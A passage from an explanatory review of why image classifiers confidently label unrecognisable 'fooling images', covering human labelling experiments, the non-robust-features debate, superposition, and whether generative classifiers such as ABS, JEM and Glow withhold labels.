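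The first reason is convincing for CPPN images, which consist of large, clear shapes. The second concerns pictures of real objects, so it shows only that networks and people differ in other ways too. Neither reason settles the case of gradient-made static. People can easily see the static, but they may not be able to see how static that a network labels "robin" differs from the static it was made from. Salvatore and colleagues found that for standard networks on small photographs, gradient ascent hardly has to change the starting noise. If the same is true of these images, people were trying to find a very faint pattern in very strong noise.

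Researchers could test this by subtracting the starting noise from the finished image, amplifying the difference and showing people the result. If people could then match it to "robin", they would have missed the pattern before because it was too faint to see. If they still couldn't, the network would be relying on something that people do not associate with robins even when they can see it.

Patterns that people fail to identify may still affect them. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that small perturbations of photographs influence people as well as networks. But the effect can be weak. In an earlier study that Dujmović and colleagues discuss, people's accuracy fell by less than 10% when researchers flashed perturbed photographs for around 70 milliseconds, whereas networks misclassify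 such pictures with high confidence.

### Letting people say that they cannot tell

In most of these experiments people had to choose a label. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, gave participants the option "cannot tell". He changed CIFAR-10 photographs more and more while keeping a network about 100% confident in its original, correct label. Five people then tried to name what was in the pictures.

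| Size of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct (%) | 85 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 9 | 8 |
| People answering "cannot tell" (%) | 7 | 0 | 11 | 37 | 78 | 83 |

The size of a change is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At the two largest sizes, people hardly ever named the object and usually said they couldn't tell. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "unrecognisable" than a failure to pick the right label from a list.

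The study is very small, with 12 to 19 answers for each altered size up to 16, except one that had 23. Scores were also low partly because people could abstain. Judging by the percentages, people named a class only seven times at the two largest sizes and were right three times, whereas guessing among ten classes would be right one time in ten. Seven answers are too few to prove anything, but they fit Lepori and Firestone's argument that people may know more than they are willing to report. These images also began as photographs, so some trace of the object may have survived.

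### Different images support different conclusions

The human experiments suggest that the images the 2014 study treated as one phenomenon fall into three groups. A few, like the chain-link fence, show the class well enough that the label is hardly a mistake, so they don't meet the definition of a fooling image. Many other CPPN images contain a visible feature of the class, such as a baseball's stitching, but people can't identify the class from it. People see nothing they can connect with the label in the static made by gradient methods.

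The relevant evidence about object structure comes from CPPN images with visible features. People and the network both respond to baseball stitching, but the network labels the image "baseball" with almost complete confidence even though it shows no ball, while people still consider several possibilities. This suggests that one visible feature can be enough for the network to assign a label.

Static generated using gradients shows that a network can be confident about images in which people find no evidence for the class. It doesn't support the same conclusion, that the network has substituted texture or single parts for structure, because people see neither a baseball's shape nor its stitching in it. It is therefore better evidence about where a network's confidence is unreliable than about which visible features the network has learned.

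Appearance alone is also not enough to sort the images. People did better than chance with the eight images of static evolved in 2014, but not with the static that Dujmović and colleagues made. Evolution might have left larger marks, such as the small central objects, whereas a gradient can spread a faint change over the whole image. The tasks and the choice of images also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

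According to Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, fooling images are also a less direct test of whether people and networks draw the boundaries between classes in the same places, because classifiers learn only to tell classes apart. The team therefore tested people on images with object-like forms instead.

None of these human experiments used the nearly black images that Gupta and colleagues' pixel search produced in 2025. People seem unlikely to see a particular object in scattered specks on black, but the 2014 images also seemed "totally unrecognizable" until experimenters asked people to match them to labels.

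## Could the networks be responding to real patterns that people miss?

Static that means nothing to people may still contain a pattern that helps identify the labelled class in real photographs. If so, the network has learned a real pattern in photographs but wrongly applies it to an image that isn't a photograph. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed this kind of explanation for adversarial perturbations in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

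### Features that predict the class but are easy to reverse

In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and each feature averages zero over all images. A feature is useful if its sign tends to match the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst perturbation δ within a fixed limit:

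$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the class in real data, but a tiny change to the image can reverse that prediction.

Suppose that small colour pictures of cats and dogs, with 3,072 values each, differ only in one faint pattern of pluses and minuses. In cat pictures, each value is 0.01 above average where the pattern has a plus and 0.01 below where it has a minus. In dog pictures, the reverse is true. All other variation is random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so nobody could see the pattern. But a classifier can take each value's difference from the average, switch its sign wherever the pattern has a minus, and add up the results. The total is typically about 31 for cats and −31 for dogs, with a standard deviation of about 14, so its sign gives the right class 98.7% of the time.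 Changing every value by 0.02, or about 5/255, can turn a typical cat total into a typical dog total.

Adding the cat pattern to static at a strength of 0.02 raises the total by about 61, twice what a typical cat picture gets. The classifier would label the static a cat with more confidence than it gives most cat pictures. This is the same linearity argument, except that the weights now follow a pattern that really distinguishes the classes.

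### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Train a standard network on the original photographs.
2. Give each training photograph a target class, chosen either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to a particular other class.
3. Perturb the photograph slightly so that the network labels it as the target class.
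4. Store it under the target class. A picture that people see as a dog might now have the label "cat".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test photographs, in per cent.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
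| Perturbed, random target classes | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, target classes by fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the stricter test because it consistently pairs each visible object with the wrong label. If the rule relabels dogs as cats, a network that learns from the visible dogs will call real dogs "cat" and score close to zero. With random targets, faint traces of robust features can get into the perturbations and help the new network. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. They can't as easily explain the results under the fixed rule, where the much stronger visible features favour the wrong label.

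The patterns in the perturbations therefore predict the class in new photographs. This counts against the view that networks respond to them only because of accidents in the training set. The patterns are enough for a fairly good classifier, but the original network, which scored 95.3%, may also have used other patterns.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made images similar to the metamers of Feather and colleagues. They took a photograph, changed an unrelated one until a standard network gave both nearly the same final representation, and gave the changed image the first photograph's label. The changed images looked more like the unrelated photographs, yet networks trained on them did well on ordinary photographs, even when their design differed from the original network's. So an image can match the representation of a frog, show no visible frog, and still contain information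 about frogs. This is surprising because networks generally failed to recognise one another's late-stage metamers. One possible reason is that a network trained on thousands of such images can learn a pattern to which an already trained network gives little weight.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that a non-robust feature responds to a small pattern that usually occurs together with a larger one that people can see. A unit that detects fur might also respond to a fine detail of fur's texture that means nothing to people on its own. Static containing only that detail could then activate the unit, even if the network had also learned what fur looks like as a whole.

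### Can a network learn real classes from static?

The relabelling experiment used photographs, but fooling images aren't made from photographs. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) tested images closer to static in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*. They generated images of random noise, perturbed each one so that a trained network would favour a randomly chosen class, and trained a second network on the results. The second network saw no real images before its test.

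Their theory explains why this could work for a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained on images that are almost uncorrelated with one another. The perturbation towards class y is then yεu, where ε is its size and

$$u = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k}{\big\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k\, y_k\, x_k \big\rVert}$$

Here x_k are the training images, y_k their labels (+1 or −1), and λ_k positive weights. So u adds the images of one class and subtracts those of the other, which means the perturbed static contains a faint blend of the training images.

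The second network learns from static images X_n + y_nεu with labels y_n. It classifies a new image z by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \mu_n\, y_n\, (X_n \cdot z)}{\sum_n \mu_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\, (u \cdot z)$$

where μ_n are again positive weights. The first term comes from the static itself and mostly cancels, because the labels were random. The second does not cancel, because each image contributes y_n × y_n = 1 times the same composite. Its sign is the first network's own decision about z. With enough pixels and enough static images, the two networks therefore agree. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, extends the theory to any data distribution, but it requires very wide networks with only two layers.

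The results for deeper networks on real datasets are much weaker. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary test images for ten classes and one kind of perturbation, with random target classes throughout.

| Dataset | Trained on perturbed real images | Trained on perturbed static |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9 | 27.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) | 54.8 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 10.2 |

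With two other kinds of perturbation, one of which altered only a few pixels, the second network, trained on static, reached 26% to 33% accuracy on the first two datasets and about 10% on CIFAR-10. A network can therefore learn something about digits and clothing from static, but on colour photographs the second network did no better than guessing.

Kumano and colleagues also report near-perfect accuracy on artificial data, but this doesn't show that static contains real class patterns. The "real" images in that test were uniform noise with random labels, so there were no true classes to learn. The second network had recovered the first one's decisions about meaningless images. A network can evidently learn another network's decision rule from perturbed static, whether or not that rule reflects anything in the world.

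Eric Wallace made a similar objection to the relabelling experiment, suggesting that the new network merely copies the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that it copies the old network's features, but point out that features specific to the training set would not have given good accuracy on new photographs. This reply is convincing for perturbed photographs. It also applies to static on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10, where the new network showed no such accuracy.

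Kumano and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks failed because noise is too unlike photographs for the second network to learn anything from it that applies to photographs. The perturbations might also have lacked the right patterns. In a linear classifier, the direction that raises a score is the same for every image, but in a deep network it can be quite different for noise and for a photograph. It would help distinguish the two explanations to take the perturbations computed on noise, add them to photographs, and train a network on the results. If that network learned the classes, the perturbations must have contained the right patterns.

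### Do other networks give the same label?

If a fooling image contains a real pattern, other networks that learned the pattern should give the image the same label. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2014 with two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They evolved 1,000 CPPN images for each network and tested them on the other network. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives the results, along with those for two MNIST networks with 300 images for each.

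| Share of evolved images, in per cent | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Same top label from both networks | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Same label, with at least 99% confidence from both | 6.1 | 27.3 |

Two networks choosing at random among 1,000 labels would agree on 0.1% of images, so the two ImageNet networks' 64.4% agreement is strong evidence that the labels on most of these images do not depend only on one network's starting weights. But when the two networks agreed, the one used to evolve the image was more confident in 96.6% of cases.

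These results make sense if a search exploits both patterns that the networks share and quirks of one network. Suppose the first network gives an image a logit of 16 for "starfish", with 7 coming from a pattern both networks have learned and 9 from its own quirks, and that all other logits are 0. Its confidence is 99.99%. The second network responds only to the shared pattern, so its logit is 7, and it also labels the image "starfish" but with 52% confidence. The shared pattern is enough to explain the label, while most of the excess confidence comes from the quirks. The 6.1% figure overstates the difference between networks, though, because many of the evolved ImageNet images did not reach 99% on their own network.

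Networks of different designs agreed less often. AlexNet gave GoogLeNet's label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network, and GoogLeNet gave AlexNet's label to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often the networks agree on photographs, but a minimum follows from their error rates. AlexNet is wrong on about 42.6% of test photographs and GoogLeNet on 31.3%, so both must give the correct label on at least 26%. For two MNIST networks with error rates of about 1%, the minimum is 98%, compared with 46.0% agreement on the evolved images. The networks therefore agree less on fooling images than on real ones, so much of what the search exploits can't be shared features that they use to classify real images.

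Two networks could also give an image the same label without responding to a real pattern. AlexNet and GoogLeNet are both convolutional networks trained on the same photographs, so they could share a weakness of the design or an accident of the training set. Networks trained on separate collections would be a better test. Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations transfer between networks trained on independently drawn samples, but the 2014 study did not try this with fooling images. A label that only one network gives usually suggests a quirk, but that network may have learned a real pattern that another missed.

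The images evolved to fool three networks, as measured by their average confidence, are weaker evidence of shared patterns than they seem. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from each network, but the search had access to all three, so it could have combined a separate quirk of each in the same image. Testing the images on a fourth network would have shown how much was shared. Agreement among networks also doesn't make a pattern visible to people, who often saw something else in images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike.

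### Perturbations that contain no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a network can be fooled without any pattern that helps on real photographs. The method uses the target network f and ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀ trained on the same data. It changes a photograph x of class y to minimise

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

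where L is the training loss and t is the target class. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, while the second keeps the other ten on the correct one. Any pattern that all the networks associate with t would raise the second term, so the search has to find something that affects f alone.

On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, these perturbations fooled f 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network give the target label only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations transferred 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule. A new network trained on images with these perturbations scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, well below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels. A network trained on images with ordinary perturbations scored 23.7%.

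Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns, in which a network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. One training label in ten was wrong. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01, although a simple classifier could have withstood one of 0.9. Stopping the training early produced a robust network.

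In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agree that adversarial perturbations can come from such flaws, and say they never meant to deny it. They argue that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, because the new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that did not transfer. A confident label alone therefore can't show whether a fooling image contains a real pattern. A search that scores images on one network will use whatever raises the score fastest, whether that is a real pattern or a quirk of the network.

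### Interference between features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a mechanism that lies between the two accounts. A layer with n numbers can represent more than n features if it gives each feature a direction and lets the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. It works because only a few features are active in any normal image. When feature i is active with strength a_i, it adds a small false signal to feature j:

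$$a_i \,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

where f_i and f_j are the two directions. The network can learn a threshold that cancels small false signals, but not the sum of a great many.

Suppose a network's "lion's mane" feature has a threshold of 1 and overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. A photograph that activates ten of them at a strength of 0.5 adds 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the mane signal, which is too little to pass the threshold. If a search finds an image that activates all 200 at the same strength, it adds 5, and the mane feature activates even though the image contains only traces of 200 other things.

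Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In real networks, they could measure superposition only indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 were easier to describe with an autoencoder, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack on photographs raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, while a weaker, single-step attack hardly changed it. However, the increase may only mean that an autoencoder needs more features to describe unfamiliar activity. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that, without a way to control superposition in real networks,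 they can't say how much of the vulnerability it causes.

None of these three accounts was tested on the fooling images of 2014, but each suggests what should happen with static that a search has made confident:

| Account | What the static contains | Labels from other networks | A new network trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Faint patterns that predict the class in photographs | Often the same | Recognises some real photographs |
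| Quirks of one network | Patterns unrelated to the class | Rarely the same | Learns nothing about real photographs |
| Superposition | Traces of many features, mostly of other things | The same if the networks' features overlap in similar ways | Learns the class only if its features overlap in similar ways |

All three explanations are compatible with modest confidence on random static, because no search has lined up the patterns or features in it. The results for perturbed static fit the first row on MNIST and the second on CIFAR-10. The evolved CPPN images fall between the two. Superposition is harder to test through transfer, but it predicts that static a network labels confidently should activate many more features than a photograph of the same class. Running the autoencoders on fooling images would test this.

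### Neither error nor knowledge

Even a pattern that predicts the class may not be a property of the object. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that researchers have wrongly assumed that whatever a network detects must be either signal or noise. Signal processing has a third category, the artefact, a product of the method that records or processes the data. For example, a lens flare in a photograph isn't random, since it helps to predict where the light source is, but the flare wasn't present in the scene itself.

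Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald found so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", yet we extend only the first to future emeralds. Past success therefore does not settle which patterns we may extend to new cases. Likewise, a faint pattern may predict "robin" in every photograph tested so far, but that gives no reason to expect a robin wherever the pattern occurs in static.

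A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artefact depends partly on our purpose. Lens flare is a defect in a scientific image, but a film director may add it deliberately. Similarly, a pattern people can't see may work well for sorting holiday photographs but be useless for deciding whether an image shows a bird at all.

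Buckner proposes checking whether different methods find the same pattern, and whether changing the pattern changes anything else. The transfer experiments are only a limited version of the first check because the networks had so much in common. The second is hard to apply to pictures, because even a real feature such as a robin's wing can be painted over in a photograph without changing the bird. Photographing the same birds with different cameras and saving the pictures in different formats would be more informative. If the pattern appeared in all the pictures, it would probably be a real feature of how robins look, but if it changed with the camera or format, the network would have learned something about how the photographs were made.

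## Would a model that also learns what images look like withhold the label?

Static can contain a pattern typical of robins without looking like a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues predicted in 2014 that a generative model might be harder to fool because it could discount its label when p(x), the probability of the image itself, is low. Researchers have since tested versions of this idea on small images. It worked well on handwritten digits, but on photographs p(x) did not reliably indicate whether an image was familiar.

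### Bayes' rule does not withhold anything by itself

A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of an image within each class. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of a label:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{c} p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}$$

The denominator is p(x). If the classes are equally common, the formula is a softmax with ln p(x|y) as the logits, so only the differences in these logits between classes affect the result.

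Suppose a model of small colour pictures has two equally common classes, cat and dog. For a photograph of a cat, ln p(x|cat) is −7,400 and ln p(x|dog) is −7,410. The lead of 10 gives

$$p(\text{cat} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10}} \approx 99.995\%$$

For an image of static, the two numbers might be −33,600 and −33,610. The lead is still 10 and the confidence is still 99.995%, although the model assigns the static a lower probability than the photograph by a factor of e^26,200. A generative classifier that only applies Bayes' rule is therefore no more likely than softmax to withhold the label. But it also computes p(x), so its designers can add a separate check.

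### Recognising a digit by drawing it

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a generative classifier with such a check, partly in response to the fooling images of 2014. They call the approach analysis by synthesis (ABS), because the model labels an image by trying to reproduce it. For each digit y, it has a separate network G_y that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of that digit. To label an image x, the program tries 8,000 random lists for each digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The digit's score is then

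$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{\lVert G_y(z) - x \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - D(z) \right] + C$$

The first term measures how far the drawing is from the image, σ sets how much a mismatch lowers the score, D(z) penalises unusual lists, and C is a constant. The score is an approximate lower limit on ln p(x|y).

The check is a small constant η in the formula for confidence:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left( e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta \right)}$$

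where α is a scaling factor. Schott and colleagues set η so that the median confidence on real test digits was 90%. If the other nine exponentials are negligible, this means that a typical digit's own exponential is about 80η, since 81/90 = 0.9. An image that fits its best digit a hundred times less well has an exponential of 0.8η and a confidence of only 1.8/10.8, or about 17%. Without η, its confidence would still be close to 100%.

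Schott and colleagues looked for fooling images by starting from random noise and using gradient ascent to raise a model's confidence in a chosen label to 90%. A standard convolutional network and an adversarially trained one both gave high confidence to unrecognisable images, but ABS did not. The paper illustrates this only with images for the digit 1 and doesn't count successes and failures.

The constant η was not enough to produce this result, since adding it to ordinary convolutional networks brought no improvement on unrecognisable images. This makes sense because a search can keep raising an ordinary logit until η is negligible. An ABS score, however, has a ceiling, and an image can approach it only by closely matching something the network for that digit can generate.

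The search may have been too weak. ABS computes its score by repeatedly improving a guess, so the researchers had to estimate its gradients instead of calculating them exactly. They acknowledge that this might give the model an unfair advantage.

### Images on which two models disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, provide better evidence, because their searches did reach high confidence on ABS. They looked for images that two models label confidently but differently, so that at least one of the models must be wrong. For models A and B and classes a and b, they raised the score

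$$\min\{\,p_A(a),\; 1-p_A(b),\; p_B(b),\; 1-p_B(a)\,\}$$

Suppose model A gives an image a 95% probability of being a 7 and 2% of being a 3, while model B gives it 90% for 3 and 20% for 7. Subtracting the 2% and the 20% from 1 gives 0.98 and 0.80, and the other two terms are 0.95 and 0.90. The score is the lowest of the four, 0.80. A score of 0.75 was high enough to count. Each search began with random noise.

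The first experiment compared nine MNIST models. Every model had a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so it could detect several digits or none. When both models in a pair were ordinary discriminative ones, people could not recognise the resulting images. When a discriminative model was paired with ABS, the image was almost always recognisable as the digit that ABS detected.

A search that can't follow a model's gradients should fail to raise the model's confidence at all. These searches started from noise and raised ABS's confidence, and the resulting images looked like digits, which answers much of the worry about weak searches. But the other model in the pair also shaped each image, so this was not an unrestricted search for images that fool ABS.

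Golan and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the difference:

- They trained one discriminative network on non-digits as well, namely scrambled digits, letters and patches of photographs. These made up four fifths of its training set. It still detected digits in meaningless images.
- ABS has one network per digit, so they trained ten separate discriminative networks, one for each digit. This did not help either.
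- They trained classifiers on features from a network that had already learned ImageNet. Pairs of these classifiers also produced unrecognisable images.

The most telling comparison used a single trained capsule network in two ways. Its final activity normally determines the digit it reports, but it also has a part that reconstructs the image for each possible digit. With the normal output, searches for confidently labelled images found meaningless ones. When the researchers instead chose the digit with the smallest reconstruction error, the searches found recognisable images. The weights were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers read the answer from the network. This is another reason not to infer from a confident label what a network has failed to represent.

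### How well the models predicted people

Looking at the images can't show how a third model would respond to them, or how people would label the ambiguous ones. Golan and colleagues therefore showed 30 people 820 images: 20 for each of the 36 pairs of models, and 100 real test digits. People rated how likely each digit was to be present, from 0% to 100%, and could rate all ten at 0%. The table shows the average correlation between a person's ratings and each model's outputs, where 1 is perfect.

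| MNIST model | All images | Disputed images | Real digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |
| Same design, also trained on non-digits | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| Capsule network, normal output | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Capsule network, reconstruction error | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Adversarially trained, limit per pixel | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
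| Adversarially trained, limit on total distance | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Gaussian density model | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| ABS | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |

ABS did best overall and on the disputed images, but worse than every discriminative model on real digits. A model's correlation rises both when it withholds a label where people see no digit and when it names the digit where they see one, so the correlation doesn't show how much of ABS's lead came from withholding.

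The Gaussian density model is also generative, but much simpler. It places a small bell curve around every training image and adds the curves up. It came second on the disputed images, but where it disagreed with ABS, the image usually looked like the digit that ABS detected. Modelling the images of each class therefore does not protect against such errors if the model is crude.

ABS does not work well on photographs. In a preliminary test, Schott and colleagues got only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. For their second experiment, Golan and colleagues therefore used a hybrid, the Joint Energy Model (JEM). It is an ordinary classifier with a second training goal that makes

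$$\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

high for real photographs. This treats the overall level of the logits z_j as a measure of ln p(x), up to a constant. Softmax discards that level, so lowering every logit by 20 leaves the confidence unchanged. Under JEM's measure, it makes the image e^20, or nearly 500 million, times less probable.

The experiment used seven models, 420 disputed images and 60 real photographs. The researchers ran it twice, each time with 30 new people and a new set of disputed images.

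| CIFAR-10 model | All images | Disputed images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 0.302 | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.268 | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.274 | 0.208 | 0.812 |
| Adversarially trained, limit per pixel | 0.387 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on total distance | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| Gaussian density model | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.133 |
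| JEM | 0.434 | 0.351 | 0.827 |

JEM has the same design as the Wide ResNet, so the gap between 0.351 and 0.162 on disputed images probably comes from JEM's second training goal. It could also come from the 20 steps that JEM, unlike the Wide ResNet, takes before labelling an image, which adjust the image's early representation to make it more probable.

The case for generative models is weaker here than on digits. On the disputed images, JEM was not significantly better than the two adversarially trained networks, which don't model p(x). The purely generative model came last, and it mislabelled 61% of ordinary test photographs. In both experiments, the average ratings of the other participants predicted a person's ratings better than any model did, so no model fully explained how people judged the images.

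The second experiment is also a poor test of withholding. In pilot runs, a minority of people gave zero to every class for every image that wasn't a real photograph. To stop this, the researchers told participants that every image contained hints of at least one class, and that anything that reminded them of a class deserved at least 25%. These instructions discouraged people from answering "none of these", which counts against any model that gives that answer.

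### Strange images that look probable

The 2014 prediction assumed that fooling images would have a low p(x). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the more general assumption that unfamiliar images have a low p(x) in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Their main model, Glow, is a reversible network that converts an image into numbers with a simple known distribution, so p(x) can be calculated exactly. They reported bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more probable image.

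| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Test images like the training set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Another collection | 2.389 (house numbers) | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |
| A single shade | 0.589 (grey) | 0.339 (black) |

The model trained on images of animals and vehicles assigned a higher probability to images of house numbers than to images of animals and vehicles. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the average gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits, or a factor of about 2^3,300 in probability. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it.

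Their explanation is that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less. For a simplified version of Glow, they estimated the difference in average ln p(x) between the two collections as

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

The three numbers are how much less the images of house numbers vary in red, green and blue. The α values depend on the model's weights, and σ² is the variance of the simple distribution. Since every term is a square times a positive number, the model gives the house-number images a higher p(x) for practically any weights. When the researchers made images greyer, p(x) rose, as the formula predicts.

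An image can have a high p(x) without being typical. If 3,072 independent values are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability density is highest where every value is 0. The density there is about e^1,536 times that of a typical sample, but sampling would practically never produce a point near it, because far more of the space lies away from the centre. Similarly, a plain grey image can have a higher p(x) than typical photographs, even though almost no photographs look like it.

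Whether a limit on p(x) would reject a fooling image depends on how the image was made. It should reject the static that direct encoding produces, since Glow assigned random noise a far lower probability than photographs. It would accept plain grey images, and might well accept smooth CPPN patterns and the nearly black images from the 2025 pixel search, though Nalisnick and colleagues tested neither.

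Rejecting images with an unusually high p(x), as well as those with an unusually low one, would exclude plain grey but still let through some images that show nothing. If static is gradually faded into grey, its p(x) goes smoothly from far below a photograph's to far above it, so at some point it must equal a typical photograph's. The image at that point passes both limits.

### The label is a small part of the picture

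A model might estimate p(x) badly and still estimate p(x|y) well enough to detect when an image doesn't fit its label. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, using versions of Glow that learn p(x|y) for each class. Knowing which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to can raise the average ln p(x) by at most ln 10, or 2.3, whereas ln p(x) is in the thousands. Training the model to make images probable therefore does little to make it learn the classes. On CIFAR-10, the basic version labelled 56.8% of photographs correctly. Giving the labels extra weight in training raised this to 83.2%, but made the model slightly worse at predicting the images.

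The same imbalance affects the check on p(x). With ten classes, a lead of about 13.8 in ln p(x|y) is enough to give the correct class 99.999% confidence. ln p(x|y) normally varies much more than that between photographs, so a photograph of a dog is not noticeably improbable under the label "cat". A search that starts from any image with an acceptable p(x) only has to gain about 14 units for its chosen class, which it could do with hardly any effect on p(x).

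Fetaya and colleagues did not search for fooling images in this way, but they found that their models easily rejected random images, in line with the figures for noise above. They then blended pairs of real images from different classes, in steps from one to the other. On MNIST, the blends became improbable, and every step passed as a real image in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed, although the same probability limit rejected about 21% of real test photographs. The blends were slightly more probable on average than the photographs. This fits the explanation for the house numbers, because blending two unrelated pictures reduces contrast.

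A blend of a horse and a lorry still contains parts of both, so it isn't a fooling image, but it shows that the check can fail without any search for images that defeat it.

To test why success on MNIST did not carry over, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of the digits with grey CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still labelled 98% of the digits correctly, but the blends now passed as they had on CIFAR-10. The classes were not much harder to tell apart, but the model now had to predict much more that had nothing to do with the digit. The researchers also constructed an artificial case in which a model is arbitrarily close to the true distribution and an attacker can still fool it undetected about half the time, so a good generative model does not guarantee in general that attacks will be detected.

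### Diffusion models as classifiers

The generative models that now produce realistic pictures from text can also label them. Many are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used two of these, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, without any further training. The program adds noise to the test image, has the model reconstruct it once for every class with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog", and repeats this at many noise levels. It then chooses the class with the smallest average error:

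$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon, t}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Here x_t is the image with noise ε added at level t, x̃ is the reconstruction, and w_t is a weight. The error approximates −ln p(x|y), so this is again classification by Bayes' rule. They also tested Parti, which generates pictures piece by piece rather than by removing noise.

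The test images were 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs, that 90 people had already labelled. Error consistency, one of the three measures in the table, is the degree to which a model and people make mistakes on the same images, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

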